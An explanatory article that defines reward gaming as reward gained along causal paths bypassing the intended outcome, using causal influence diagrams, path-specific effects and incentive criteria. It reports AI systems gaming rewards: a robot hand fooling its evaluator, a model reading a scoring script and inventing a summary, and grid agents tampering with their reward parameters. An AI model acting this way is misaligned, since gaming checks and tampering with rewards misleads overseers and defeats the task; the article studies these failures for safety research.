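# Defining reward gaming by causal paths that bypass the intended outcome

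## What are a reward, a target and a causal influence diagram?

Reward gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, happens when an AI system scores well on the measure its designers set without doing what they wanted. One way to define it precisely is to draw the causes of the reward as a diagram, mark the variable the designer cares about, and call it gaming when the system raises its reward along paths that do not run through that variable. No single paper seems to state this definition in full, but parts of it appear in related formal work, much of it on the incentives of AI agents. The main tool in that work is the causal influence diagram.

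### Why designers reward a stand-in

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent takes an action, a program or person returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more frequent. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A denotes the action, R the reward, and Y the target variable, which represents the outcome the designer wants. R is always the number that the scoring process actually produces, including any mistakes. A score that a language model is instructed to maximise also counts as a reward.

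Designers usually can't compute Y. If they could, they would reward Y and the problem would mostly go away. In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give a classroom example. A teacher wants students to learn but can only mark their homework, so a student can earn marks by copying right answers from another student without learning anything.

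The post's AI examples show how such a stand-in can fail to match the thing it stands for. Sometimes the designer leaves out a condition, as when a robot arm flipped a Lego block over instead of stacking it. Sometimes the designer adds small rewards along the way to make learning easier, and the agent pursues those instead. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the goal was to finish the race quickly, but the agent also got points for hitting green blocks, so it circled the same blocks over and over. Having people judge outcomes helps, since recognising a good outcome is often easier than writing down what makes it good, but people can misjudge. A simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it looked to the human evaluator as if it were grasping the object. Designers can also make wrong assumptions about a simulator's physics, which let a simulated robot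 that was supposed to learn to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Under the divergence test, which applies this definition to individual cases, a solution is gaming if the reward is high but the intended outcome is absent.

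Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) use a similar definition in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They count an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and the evaluation function scores it highly. They built eight settings that offer a chance to game, and every frontier model they tested gamed at least some of the time in a majority of them. In one setting, the model has to complete a set of tasks, each described in its own file, but the file that should contain an article to summarise is empty. The instructions explain that the scoring code checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the missing article, read the scoring script, and made up a summary. This is gaming under the divergence test because the score is high even though there was no article to summarise.

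*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". It includes cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the reward is reasonable but the environment contains a glitch or an omission, and it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Both newer wordings shift the emphasis slightly, from failing to reach the intended outcome to taking an unintended action or getting the reward in an unintended way. The difference matters because an agent might reach the intended outcome in a way nobody intended.

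A surprising solution isn't necessarily gaming either. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a 37th move that astonished human experts and turned out to be pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put this move at one end of a spectrum and the flipped block at the other, and they acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The divergence test compares only the reward and the outcome, so it leaves out how the reward came about. A causal diagram can add that information.

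### Drawing the diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others represent what it maximises. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a machine learning system that recommends how many calories a person should eat.

The system chooses the recommended calorie intake, so this is a decision node. Its goal is to maximise the user's fitness, which is a utility node. In a diagram of reward gaming, R is the utility node. The other two variables, the user's physical activity and the step count on a fitness tracker, are chance nodes, which are variables the system does not choose directly.

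Calorie intake and physical activity both affect fitness, so each has an arrow to it. Physical activity also affects the step count, so another arrow connects those two. The last arrow runs from the step count to the decision. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which marks something the agent can observe before it chooses. The system can see the step count but can't measure physical activity itself, so there is no link from activity to the decision. Authors usually draw information links as dotted lines.

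A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as physical activity → step count → calorie intake → fitness. No directed path may lead back to where it started, so the system cannot observe the user's later fitness before making the recommendation that helps cause it.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule that a graph should have a directed path from one variable to another exactly when changing the first from outside could affect the second. This rule constrains the graph a good deal, but the modeller can still split one variable into several, merge several into one, or leave some out. The paper keeps the utility node even though a finished system may no longer receive any reward, on the grounds that such a system still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training. The diagram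 therefore remains useful for predicting what the system does.

The diagrams come from decision analysis, the study of how to make complicated choices well. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to value information that the Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. A decision tree, which gives each possible course of events its own branch, would have been too big. Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the method in a 1981 technical report. Readers had to track down copies until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed the report in 2005, according to Horvitz's *From the Guest Editor…* (2005).

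In these early influence diagrams, an arrow into a chance node meant only that one variable carried information about another, whether or not it caused it. Decision analysts avoided talking about causation, largely because nobody had defined it precisely. In 1994, Heckerman and Shachter's *A Decision-Based View of Causality* illustrated the problem with a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whichever side the gambler picks, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win, even though switching the bet on any particular toss would switch the result. Heckerman and Shachter introduced the name "causal influence diagram" for a class of diagrams that fixes this problem, linking decision analysis to the causal graphs that Judea Pearl and others were developing at the time. Their condition covered only what lies downstream of a decision. In the later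 work on AI agents, information links have a special role, but every other arrow has to represent a cause.

Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a system will behave after it is trained to maximise a given objective.

### A summary and its reader

Suppose a language model writes a summary of an article and a reader scores it. Let Y be 1 if the summary is accurate and 0 if it isn't, and let T be 1 if its tone is confident and 0 if it isn't. The reader's score is

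R = 4Y + 2T + 2YT.

Accuracy alone is worth four points and a confident tone alone is worth two. The last term adds two more when the summary has both. The model has four options:

| Action (A) | Y | T | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guess | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 8 |

In the diagram, A is the decision node, Y and T are chance nodes, and R is the utility node. The directed paths A → Y → R and A → T → R both lead from the action to the reward, because what the model writes determines the summary's accuracy (Y) and tone (T), and both raise the score. The target variable is Y, so the path through T is a bypassing path, a chain of causes from action to reward that does not pass through the target. A modeller who left out tone would have to draw an arrow directly from A to R, which would also bypass Y.

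The numbers are invented, but the two routes are realistic. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe nearly the same case, in which a person gives good feedback to a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly votes in Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different models, encourage various traits. Factual correctness scored 0.11 and confident statements scored 0.10, so the real voters gave tone relatively more weight than the imaginary reader does.

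Y has to mean the summary's accuracy itself, not the reader's impression of it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive a model's outputs were and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones, and that assertiveness also distorted their judgement of errors. A confident tone may therefore appeal to readers partly by making them believe that the summary is accurate. If one added a node for that belief between T and R, the path would still not pass through Y. Heckerman and Shachter recommend checking such definitions with the clarity test, which decision analysts use. A variable passes if a clairvoyant, who sees past, present and future with certainty, could tell its value. "Accurate" does not pass as it stands, but "every statement in the summary has support in the article" comes much closer.

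### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

A graph shows which variables can affect which, but not by how much. For that the modeller needs equations, and a causal graph together with its equations is a structural causal model. In the form that Everitt and colleagues took over from Pearl in 2021, it has four parts:

- the variables in the graph;
- a background variable for each of them, which gathers up whatever the graph leaves out;
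- a function for each variable, which fixes its value from its direct causes and its background variable;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

All the randomness comes from the background variables. Once they have values, the functions determine everything else. A decision node is the exception, because it has no function until the agent has a policy. Adding a policy turns the influence diagram and its equations into an ordinary structural causal model. In the summary example, the table gives the functions for Y and T, the formula above is the function for R, and nothing is random.

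An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. For example, an editor might rewrite every summary in a confident tone, without changing the facts, before the reader sees it. T is then 1 whatever the model wrote. The constant 1 replaces the function for T, the arrow from A to T disappears from the diagram, and the other functions stay the same. The score becomes R = 2 + 6Y, which gives 8 for an accurate summary and 2 for an inaccurate one. The standard notation for this intervention is do(T = 1).

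Setting the tone is different from observing it. If a model's summaries tend to sound confident when they are accurate, a confident tone is evidence of accuracy. Once the editor rewrites every summary to sound confident, readers can no longer use the tone to judge accuracy.

A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened: given what took place, what would have followed if one thing had been different? For this, chance matters. Let the reader's mood add one point on a good day and nothing on a bad one, and suppose that an accurate and confident summary comes back with a score of 9. What would it have scored in a hedged tone? The formula gives 8 without the mood, so this was a good day. Keep the good day and the accurate facts, set T to 0, and work out the score again: 4 + 1 = 5. Someone who asked before the scoring, with no knowledge of the day, could only have answered "4 or 5".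 The shorthand for the score under the changed tone is R with the subscript T = 0. (The mood was for illustration only, and the example does without it from here on.)

Ordinary influence diagrams cannot answer counterfactual questions like these. In their 1995 paper *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter pointed this out and proposed a stricter form of diagram that can. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper on agent incentives cites the statistician Philip Dawid's 2002 objection that the exact functions this form requires force modellers to specify relationships they may know nothing about, and that their choice can change the answer to a counterfactual question. The objection matters for reward gaming because path-specific effects, which count an action's influence only along chosen paths, are counterfactual quantities. The invented reader's formula is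 stipulated, so every such question has one answer, but a researcher studying a real reader has to estimate the formula from the scores.

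## How can gaming be defined by the path along which reward rises?

When the model in the summary example switches from the plain guess to an accurate, confident summary, its score rises from 0 to 8. Part of the rise comes from accuracy, which the designer wants, and part comes from tone. Under the path test, which separates the two, an agent games to the extent that it raises its reward along paths that do not pass through the target variable.

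The words "to the extent that" make gaming a matter of degree under the path test, whereas the divergence test only classifies a summary as gaming or not. For example, two out of eight points could come from gaming, provided there is a way to work out how many points each path contributed.

### Close relatives of the test

Researchers who build reward models have come close to stating this definition. A reward model learns from people's judgements to score answers in their place, and it is a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) sorts the features of an answer into those that cause the true reward and those that don't, such as length or a stylistic bias. In an ordinary reward model, both kinds have an arrow to the predicted reward. The paper describes the path from the causal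 features as desired and says that the path from the others "leads to reward hacking". It calls those other features "non-causal", which can be confusing, because length does affect R, the reward that the model computes, even though it doesn't cause the true reward. Gaming the model by writing more depends on that effect.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates how such an arrow can arise. In the simulation, a hidden variable called user engagement raises both the quality of a response's content and its length. People's preferences depend on content alone. The reward model is given the exact length but only a noisy estimate of the content, so it uses length as extra evidence and gives it a positive weight. Padding a response without changing its content then raises the reward by the added length times that weight. Removing the statistical influence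 of length before fitting the model reduces the weight to about zero, which also removes the gain from padding. This experiment is the simplest form of the path test, because extra length adds the same reward whatever the content is. The summary example is harder because a confident tone adds more reward when the summary is accurate.

Mateusz's *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness* finds the same causal structure in one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The post draws a causal chain from an intervention to the target it should improve, and from the target to a measure of it. A problem arises when the intervention also has a direct connection to the measure. Scott Garrabrant's earlier taxonomy attributed this kind of failure to noise in the measure. Mateusz argues that this noise must be the direct connection,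 because it cannot be a background variable, which no intervention affects. In the post, a Goodhart failure is a mistake by someone who would have chosen a different intervention with better knowledge. The path test instead concerns an agent that benefits from the direct connection, whether or not anyone has made a mistake.

### Path-specific effects

In medicine, statisticians faced the problem of dividing a gain among several paths. A variable that lies between a cause and its effect is called a mediator, and mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect goes through it. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), James Robins and Sander Greenland formalised such questions in 1992, for example what fraction of the effect of giving up smoking on heart attacks bypasses high blood pressure. They called the part that bypasses the mediator the pure direct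 effect. Judea Pearl adopted their definition in 2001 under the name "natural direct effect".

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) also generalises the idea to any set of paths. In one of its examples, hiring discrimination, an applicant's sex might influence the decision both directly and through qualifications. Only the direct influence is at issue in court. In a 1996 ruling, one court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". In a case of possible gaming, the question is whether the score would have risen if the action had changed the tone but not the accuracy.

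To compute a path-specific effect, choose a baseline action, written a₀ here, and compare the agent's actual action a with it:

1. Work out the value of every variable under a₀.
2. Go through the equations again with the action a. Where an arrow belongs to one of the chosen paths, put in the new value. For every other arrow, put in the value from step 1.
3. Subtract the reward under a₀ from the reward that comes out of step 2.

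The background variables keep the same values throughout, so a reader in a good mood stays in a good mood. In Pearl's notation, the modeller replaces each variable's function f with a version that takes new inputs along the chosen arrows and baseline inputs along the rest. The modeller then computes the total effect of the action in this altered model. Ward and colleagues describe the same procedure as using a baseline decision wherever the calculation should ignore the actual one.

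For the summary example, write the reader's formula as r(y, t) = 4y + 2t + 2yt, and let Y(a) and T(a) be the accuracy and tone that result from action a. The effect along the tone path is then

r(Y(a₀), T(a)) − r(Y(a₀), T(a₀)).

The first term takes its accuracy from one action and its tone from another. With the plain guess as a₀ and "both" as a, it describes a summary that is as inaccurate as the plain guess and as confident as the better summary. The three effects are:

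- total effect: r(1, 1) − r(0, 0) = 8
- effect through accuracy alone: r(1, 0) − r(0, 0) = 4
- effect through tone alone: r(0, 1) − r(0, 0) = 2

Pearl stresses that this method switches off paths rather than fixing variables. A drug company that removes the headaches its drug causes has not fixed every patient's headaches at zero, because people also get headaches for other reasons.

The difference affects which models count as gaming. Suppose that the model drops its hedges whenever it has the facts right, so that accuracy produces a confident tone. The diagram gains an arrow from Y to T, and with it the path A → Y → T → R, which runs through the target. A model that only gets the facts right now scores 8, and all 8 points come through the target. Under Pearl's definition, the bypassing path contributes nothing. T has two incoming arrows, and only the one straight from A lies on that path.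 The model did nothing to its tone except get the facts right, so the tone stays plain when accuracy's input to it is held at the baseline. If an editor instead forced every summary into a plain tone, the score would fall to 4, and the model would wrongly appear to have gained the other 4 points by bypassing the target.

### The two points that need both paths

In the original diagram, without that extra arrow, the effects through accuracy and tone add up to 6, but the total effect is 8. The other 2 points come from the term 2YT, which statisticians call an interaction.

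How much the tone path contributes therefore depends on whether the summary is accurate. A confident tone adds 2 points to an inaccurate summary, but it adds 4 to an accurate one, raising the score from 4 to 8. Tone thus accounts for either 2 or 4 of the 8 points, and accuracy for the remaining 6 or 4.

Pearl proves a general rule that explains the mismatch. The total effect equals the effect of the switch along one set of paths, minus the effect of the reverse switch along the remaining paths. Here, switching from the plain guess to "both" through accuracy alone adds 4 points. Switching back through tone alone lowers the score from 8 to 4, an effect of −4. The total effect is therefore 4 − (−4) = 8. If the reward were a plain weighted sum, a switch along the tone path and its reverse would have effects of the same size, and the separate effects would add up to the total effect.

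*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) reviews the names that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gave to the parts of a total effect. His scheme has a single mediator, here accuracy, and treats every path that bypasses it as direct, including the path through tone. The table applies the scheme to the switch from the plain guess to "both", and to a case in which a human editor corrects the facts before the reader sees the summary, so the model contributes only a confident tone.

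| Part of the effect | In the example | Plain guess to "both" | Facts corrected by an editor, model adds tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | what tone adds to an inaccurate summary | 2 | 2 |
| Reference interaction | what tone adds on top because the summary would have been accurate anyway | 0 | 2 |
| Mediated interaction | what the model adds by supplying accuracy and tone together | 2 | 0 |
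| Pure indirect effect | what accuracy adds to a plainly worded summary | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 4 |

The value of the tone path is ambiguous only because of the mediated interaction. When the editor supplies the accuracy, the interaction is zero and the tone path has a single value, 4. When the model changes accuracy and tone at once, the interaction is 2 points, which depend on both changes and can be assigned to either path. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call that choice "somewhat arbitrary" in many settings.

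Tone can also be treated as a second mediator, using Gao and colleagues' ten-part scheme for mediators that don't affect each other. Seven of the parts are zero here because the action affects the score only through accuracy and tone. The other three are 4 for accuracy, 2 for tone and 2 for the interaction between them. This separates the interaction from the other effects, but we still have to choose whether to count its 2 points as gaming.

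The problem is plainer with a more extreme reader, whose score is R = 8YT, so that a summary earns points only if it is both accurate and confident. Each path alone has an effect of 0, but together they have an effect of 8. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example of this from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works. For the reader who scores 8YT, tone accounts for none of the gain if accuracy stays at its baseline, and all of it if the summary is already accurate.

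Each figure can be useful. In the original example, the model could have gained 2 from tone without getting the facts right, which matters to a designer who worries that tone will replace accuracy. The model would lose 4 if the reader saw its accurate summary in a plain tone, which matters to a designer who wants to know how much a repair would change the score. Splitting the interaction evenly gives 3 for tone and 5 for accuracy, which looks fair but doesn't correspond to any summary that someone could write.

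Pearl's definition gives 2, since it holds everything off the chosen path at the baseline. Daniel and colleagues think effects of this kind are often the easiest to interpret, for instance when the baseline is a standard medical treatment. They also show that dividing each effect by the sum of the effects doesn't give each path's share of the total effect, because the sum generally differs from the total. If tone contributes 2 points to a sum of 6, its share appears to be a third, but it is a quarter of the actual gain of 8.

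The number of possible answers grows quickly as the diagram gets larger. With two mediators, one of which affects the other, there are four paths from the action to the outcome, including one that avoids both mediators. Daniel and colleagues count eight versions of each path's effect and 24 ways to choose one version per path so that the four add up to the total effect. For a diagram with many paths, it seems more honest to give the gain along the bypassing paths as a range, calculated by holding the target first at its baseline value and then at its actual value. For the switch from the plain guess to "both", the range is 2 to 4.

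### Four summaries under the two tests

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) writes the divergence test as an inequality that holds when some action in some situation has a proxy reward (the one used in training) far above its true reward. Like the path test, this test allows for degrees, because the gap between the two rewards can be larger or smaller. But measuring the gap requires putting the two rewards on one scale. "Both" has no gap if an accurate summary is truly worth 8 points and an inaccurate one nothing, but it has a gap of 4 if an accurate summary is worth 4.

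*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, which applies to a pair of reward functions and not to any particular behaviour. A proxy is hackable if it ever ranks a worse policy above a better one. The invented reader's score is hackable because a model that writes accurate, confident summaries three times out of four and plain guesses otherwise averages 6 points, while a model that always writes accurate summaries in a plain tone averages only 4. The first model is right only 75% of the time. However, the policy with the highest score writes accurate, confident summaries every time. As the paper points out, we can't tell from hackability alone whether training will produce a good or bad policy.

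To compare the divergence test with the path test on single summaries, we use a plain guess as the baseline action. A plain guess normally gets 0 points, so we count any reward above 0 as high.

| Case | Score | Accurate? | Gain through tone | Divergence test | Path test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model adds only tone | 2 | no | 2 | gaming | gaming |
| The model adds accuracy and tone | 8 | yes | 2 to 4 | not gaming | gaming in part |
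| The reader overrates a plain guess by mistake | 6 | no | 0 | gaming | not gaming |
| An editor corrects the facts, the model adds only tone | 8 | yes | 4 | not gaming | gaming |

The tests give the same result for the inaccurate summary written in a confident tone. The score is above zero, the summary is wrong, and the whole gain came through tone.

They disagree about the summary that is both accurate and confident. It passes the divergence test because the intended outcome is present, but 2 to 4 of its points came by a path that bypasses the target. Calling part of a good summary gaming stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. One reason to count those points anyway is that rewarding this summary in training strengthens the confident tone along with the accuracy, and the tone still earns 2 points on an article the model can't understand. But the designer may be happy with a confident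 tone in accurate summaries, in which case accuracy alone was too narrow a target.

In the third row, the reader means to give a plain guess 0 points but presses the wrong key and gives it 6. We assume the slip would have added 6 points to any summary. The reward is high and the summary is inaccurate, so this is gaming under the divergence test. The path test does not count the slip, because it adds 6 points under the baseline as well. The model's action is the same as the baseline here, so the effect has to be zero, but the plain guess would not gain through tone under any other baseline either. Compared with "accuracy only", for example, it loses 4 points, all of them through accuracy. If something in the model's writing had caused the slip, the answer would be different, because the diagram would then need an arrow from the action to the slip, and the extra points would have come along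 a bypassing path.

In the last row, by contrast, the editor corrects the facts whatever the model writes, so the plain guess would have scored 4 and the confident version scores 8. The divergence test does not flag this case, because the outcome is good and the reward is high. But the model contributed nothing to the accuracy and affected the score only through its tone, which added 4 points. A designer who looked only at finished summaries could not distinguish this model from one that gets the facts right itself.

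### What the diagram adds and what it costs

The cases with the slip and the editor show the clearest advantage of the path test: it credits or blames the agent only for what the agent caused. The test doesn't excuse the agent because someone else produced a good outcome, or blame it for someone else's mistakes. This matters most when many contributors work on the same result.

The path test also measures how much each path changes the reward. It is safer to report these amounts in points than as percentages of the total effect, because paths can work against each other. Suppose a model switches from accurate summaries in a plain tone to inaccurate ones in a confident tone, and its score falls from 4 to 2. The change in tone adds 4 points if accuracy is held at its old level and 2 points if it is held at its new one. Expressing either gain as a percentage of a total effect of −2 would make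 no sense, but the tone path still raises the score while bypassing accuracy. If a reader added more than 4 points for a confident tone even when the summary was inaccurate, the switch would raise the overall score.

A diagram also shows where to make a repair. *AI Finds A Way* notes that a flawed reward generally calls for a change in what the agent is rewarded for, while a loophole in the environment usually calls for a change to the environment. The bypassing path A → T → R has two arrows, and cutting either one closes it. The designer could train readers to ignore tone, which removes the arrow from T to R, or have an editor put every summary into the same tone, which removes the arrow from A to T. The choice of tone affects the reward for accuracy, because getting the facts right adds 6 points if every summary is confident but only 4 if every summary is plain. Neither repair would help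 with the reader's slip, because tone had nothing to do with it.

The path test requires a causal model. The divergence test requires the score and a way to check whether the summary is accurate. The path test also requires the score of a summary that combines the accuracy of one action with the tone of another. The reader may never have seen such a summary, and its score can be hard or impossible to estimate from data. A mistake in the causal diagram can also make the result wrong. If the modeller forgets about tone and draws only the path through accuracy, the path test cannot detect any gaming, however the model earned its points.

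The other cost is the baseline. The same accurate and confident summary gets three different results from three baselines:

- Compared with the plain guess, it gains 8 points, of which 2 to 4 came through tone.
- Compared with "accuracy only", it gains 4 points, all through tone.
- Compared with "tone only", it gains 6 points, all through accuracy.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use a version of Pearl's definition in which every effect is relative to a default action. The equations don't determine the right default, and choosing one is partly a judgement about what the agent ought to have done.

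### Use, incentive and reason

The path test as stated concerns an action's effect, and it counts the agent as having used the bypass if its reward rose along that path. People who accuse a system of gaming often mean instead that the system had an incentive to use the bypass, or that the extra reward was its reason for acting. The effect, the incentive and the reason don't always occur together.

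An agent can have the incentive without using the bypass. If the model writes an accurate summary in a plain tone, it scores 4 and gains nothing from tone, although a confident tone would have added 4 points. The incentive comes from the diagram and the reader's formula, so it exists whatever the model does. Ward and colleagues identify incentives of this kind directly from the graph. A person has to look at a system's output before judging it, so the system can get better feedback by using its output to influence that person.

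An agent can also use the bypass for reasons other than the extra reward. For example, the model may have learned a confident tone from newspaper articles and would write that way for any reader, but its tone still raises the score by 2 to 4 points. Farquhar and colleagues allow for this possibility in discussing "delicate" parts of the environment, such as a person's political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a suitable reward for. An agent with no incentive to control such a variable may still affect it systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. They treat influence as intentional when the agent has an incentive to control the variable and does influence it. By that standard, the model with the newspaper habit would count as intending its effect on tone, since this reader rewards tone. Under a stricter account, intent would depend on whether the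 model would have written differently for a reader who didn't reward tone.

Finally, an agent can try to use the bypass and get nothing from it. Suppose the model adopts a confident tone to win points, but an editor puts every summary into plain language before the reader sees it. The gain through tone is zero, so this doesn't count as gaming under the path test, even though the model tried.

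## When does an agent have an incentive to use a bypassing path?

The model has an incentive to write in a confident tone unless the editor is in place, in which case its choice of tone can't change its score. Formally, an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to more reward.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced the concept as a "control incentive" to correct an earlier definition, under which an agent had an incentive over a variable if it would benefit from being able to set it at will. By that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could cause it. The newer definition covers only variables that the agent's decision can influence. In the paper's example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture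 online, which affects attendance and therefore test results. The lecturer would like fewer students to fall ill, but has no control incentive over illness because the decision doesn't affect it.

### Two copies of one decision

The test for an incentive over tone starts with the action that earns the most reward. For the invented reader (R = 4Y + 2T + 2YT), this is the accurate and confident summary, which scores 8. The test then keeps accuracy fixed and changes the tone to what another action would have produced. A plain guess would have produced a plain tone, which lowers the reward to r(1, 0) = 4. Because the reward changes, the model has an instrumental control incentive over tone. It also has the incentive over accuracy that the designer hoped to create, since r(0, 1) = 2.

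In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the test by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through the variable in question, and the other influences it in every other way. If the first copy can affect the reward, the agent has the incentive. In Pearl's terms, the first copy's effect on the reward is the effect of the action through the variable. The baseline is the best policy, so the modeller doesn't have to choose one as they do in the path test.

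Under the definition in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper on agent incentives, an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if changing that variable could change the expected reward under every optimal policy. An agent may therefore have no such incentive over the bypassing variable when gaming and honest work earn the same reward. Suppose a reader gives 8 points to any summary that is accurate, confident or both. A model can earn all 8 with a confident guess. But an accurate and confident summary also earns 8, and would still earn 8 if its tone became plain. Since at least one optimal policy gains nothing from tone, the model has no instrumental control incentive over it. The model doesn't need the bypass, but using it doesn't lower the reward.

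### What a missing path rules out

The diagram alone is often enough to rule out an incentive. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over a variable exactly when a directed path leads from the action through that variable to the utility node. The path is necessary because the action can change the variable only if a directed path leads from the action to the variable, and the variable can change the reward only if a directed path leads from the variable to the reward. If either path is missing, the action can't affect the reward through that variable.

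Conversely, when a diagram has such a path, Everitt and colleagues prove only that some equations would create the incentive. The actual equations may not. For example, a reader who scores R = 4Y sees the tone but ignores it, and a cautious modeller who doesn't know this will still draw an arrow from T to R. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive if the path is missing, but if the path is present, it shows only that one is possible. It also can't show how strong an incentive is, or which of two is stronger.

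The criterion applies to individual variables, but a variable can lie both on a path through the target and on a path that bypasses it. Suppose that accuracy (Y) and tone (T) both affect the reader's belief that the summary is accurate (B). The paths A → Y → B → R and A → T → B → R then both run through B. The model would have an incentive to influence B even if getting the facts right were the only way to do so, so this incentive does not show that a bypass exists. A bypass exists if a directed path still leads from the action to the reward after the target variable is deleted from the diagram. Without such a path, no action can change the reward while the target stays fixed. If there is one, gaming is possible, but whether it increases the reward depends on the equations.

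The absence of a path rules out an incentive only if the rest of the system stays as the diagram shows it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, where an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, which depends directly on the action, so no path runs from the action through the state of the world to the score. Yet the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because training adjusts the critic's scores to predict the real reward. The criterion misses this because it covers a single decision, and the critic is a second decision-maker that adapts.

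### Two routes to the same reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the criterion to analyse reward tampering, in which an agent influences the process that computes its reward. One example is a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code with the right sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to rewrite the score.

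In their model, a reward function turns the state of the world into a number, and a reward parameter, Θ, determines which states it scores highly. The implemented parameter Θ₂ is the one in force at step 2. The intended parameter Θ* is the one that would encourage the task the user has in mind. If the state at that step is S₂, the agent receives R(S₂; Θ₂), while the intended reward is R(S₂; Θ*). The implemented parameter can change from one step to the next, either because the user updates it or because the agent interferes. The agent's first action can therefore reach the reward in two ways:

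- A₁ → S₂ → R₂: the agent changes the world, and the reward function scores the result.
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂: the agent changes how the reward function scores.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an earlier version of this diagram in terms close to those of the path test. They colour the paths through the state green, calling them "the way we want the agent to get reward", and colour the unwanted paths through the reward function red. According to the 2021 paper, the paths through the state are preferable because users benefit from the state of the world and rarely from the reward parameter itself. Both works use the two kinds of path to find incentives, but neither measures how much of a particular reward came through each.

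The paper's example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. At each step the reward is

R = (diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid. When the agent steps on that tile, the parameter changes sign. When the agent steps on the user's tile, both parameters are set to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Both start at the opposite values, so at first the agent earns points for rocks and loses them for diamonds. The table gives the reward per step for three possible contents of the goal area.

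| In the goal area | Starting parameters | Intended parameters | Both set to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An optimal standard agent, meaning one that maximises whatever reward it receives, sets both parameters to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds alike.

The path test compares an agent that does this with one that stands still. At a step when the first agent has brought one object of each kind into the goal area, its reward is 2 and the idle agent's is 0. Moving the objects without changing the parameters would have earned 0, and so would changing the parameters with nothing in the goal area. The whole gain comes from the interaction between the two changes, as it did with the reader who rewarded only summaries that were both accurate and confident, so the contribution of the path through the parameters ranges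 from 0 to 2. The incentive test gives a definite answer because it starts from the optimal policy. Returning the parameters to their starting values while leaving the objects in place lowers the reward from 2 to 0.

In the earlier version of the grid, the agent could push a word that determined which objects earned reward, a mechanic borrowed from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Diamonds earned reward at first, but there were more rocks. Everitt and colleagues trained a standard agent in this grid, and it quickly learned to push the word so that rocks earned reward, and then to collect them. It earned more reward than an agent redesigned to have no incentive to do this, but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

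### Permitted changes to the reward function

An agent can gain reward along the red path without tampering. Suppose the agent goes straight to the user, who corrects the parameters, and then brings in the diamond. Its reward at that step is 1, when it would have been −1 under the starting parameters. The agent gained these 2 points by influencing the reward function as the designers wanted, so a rule that counted every gain through Θ as gaming would misclassify this one.

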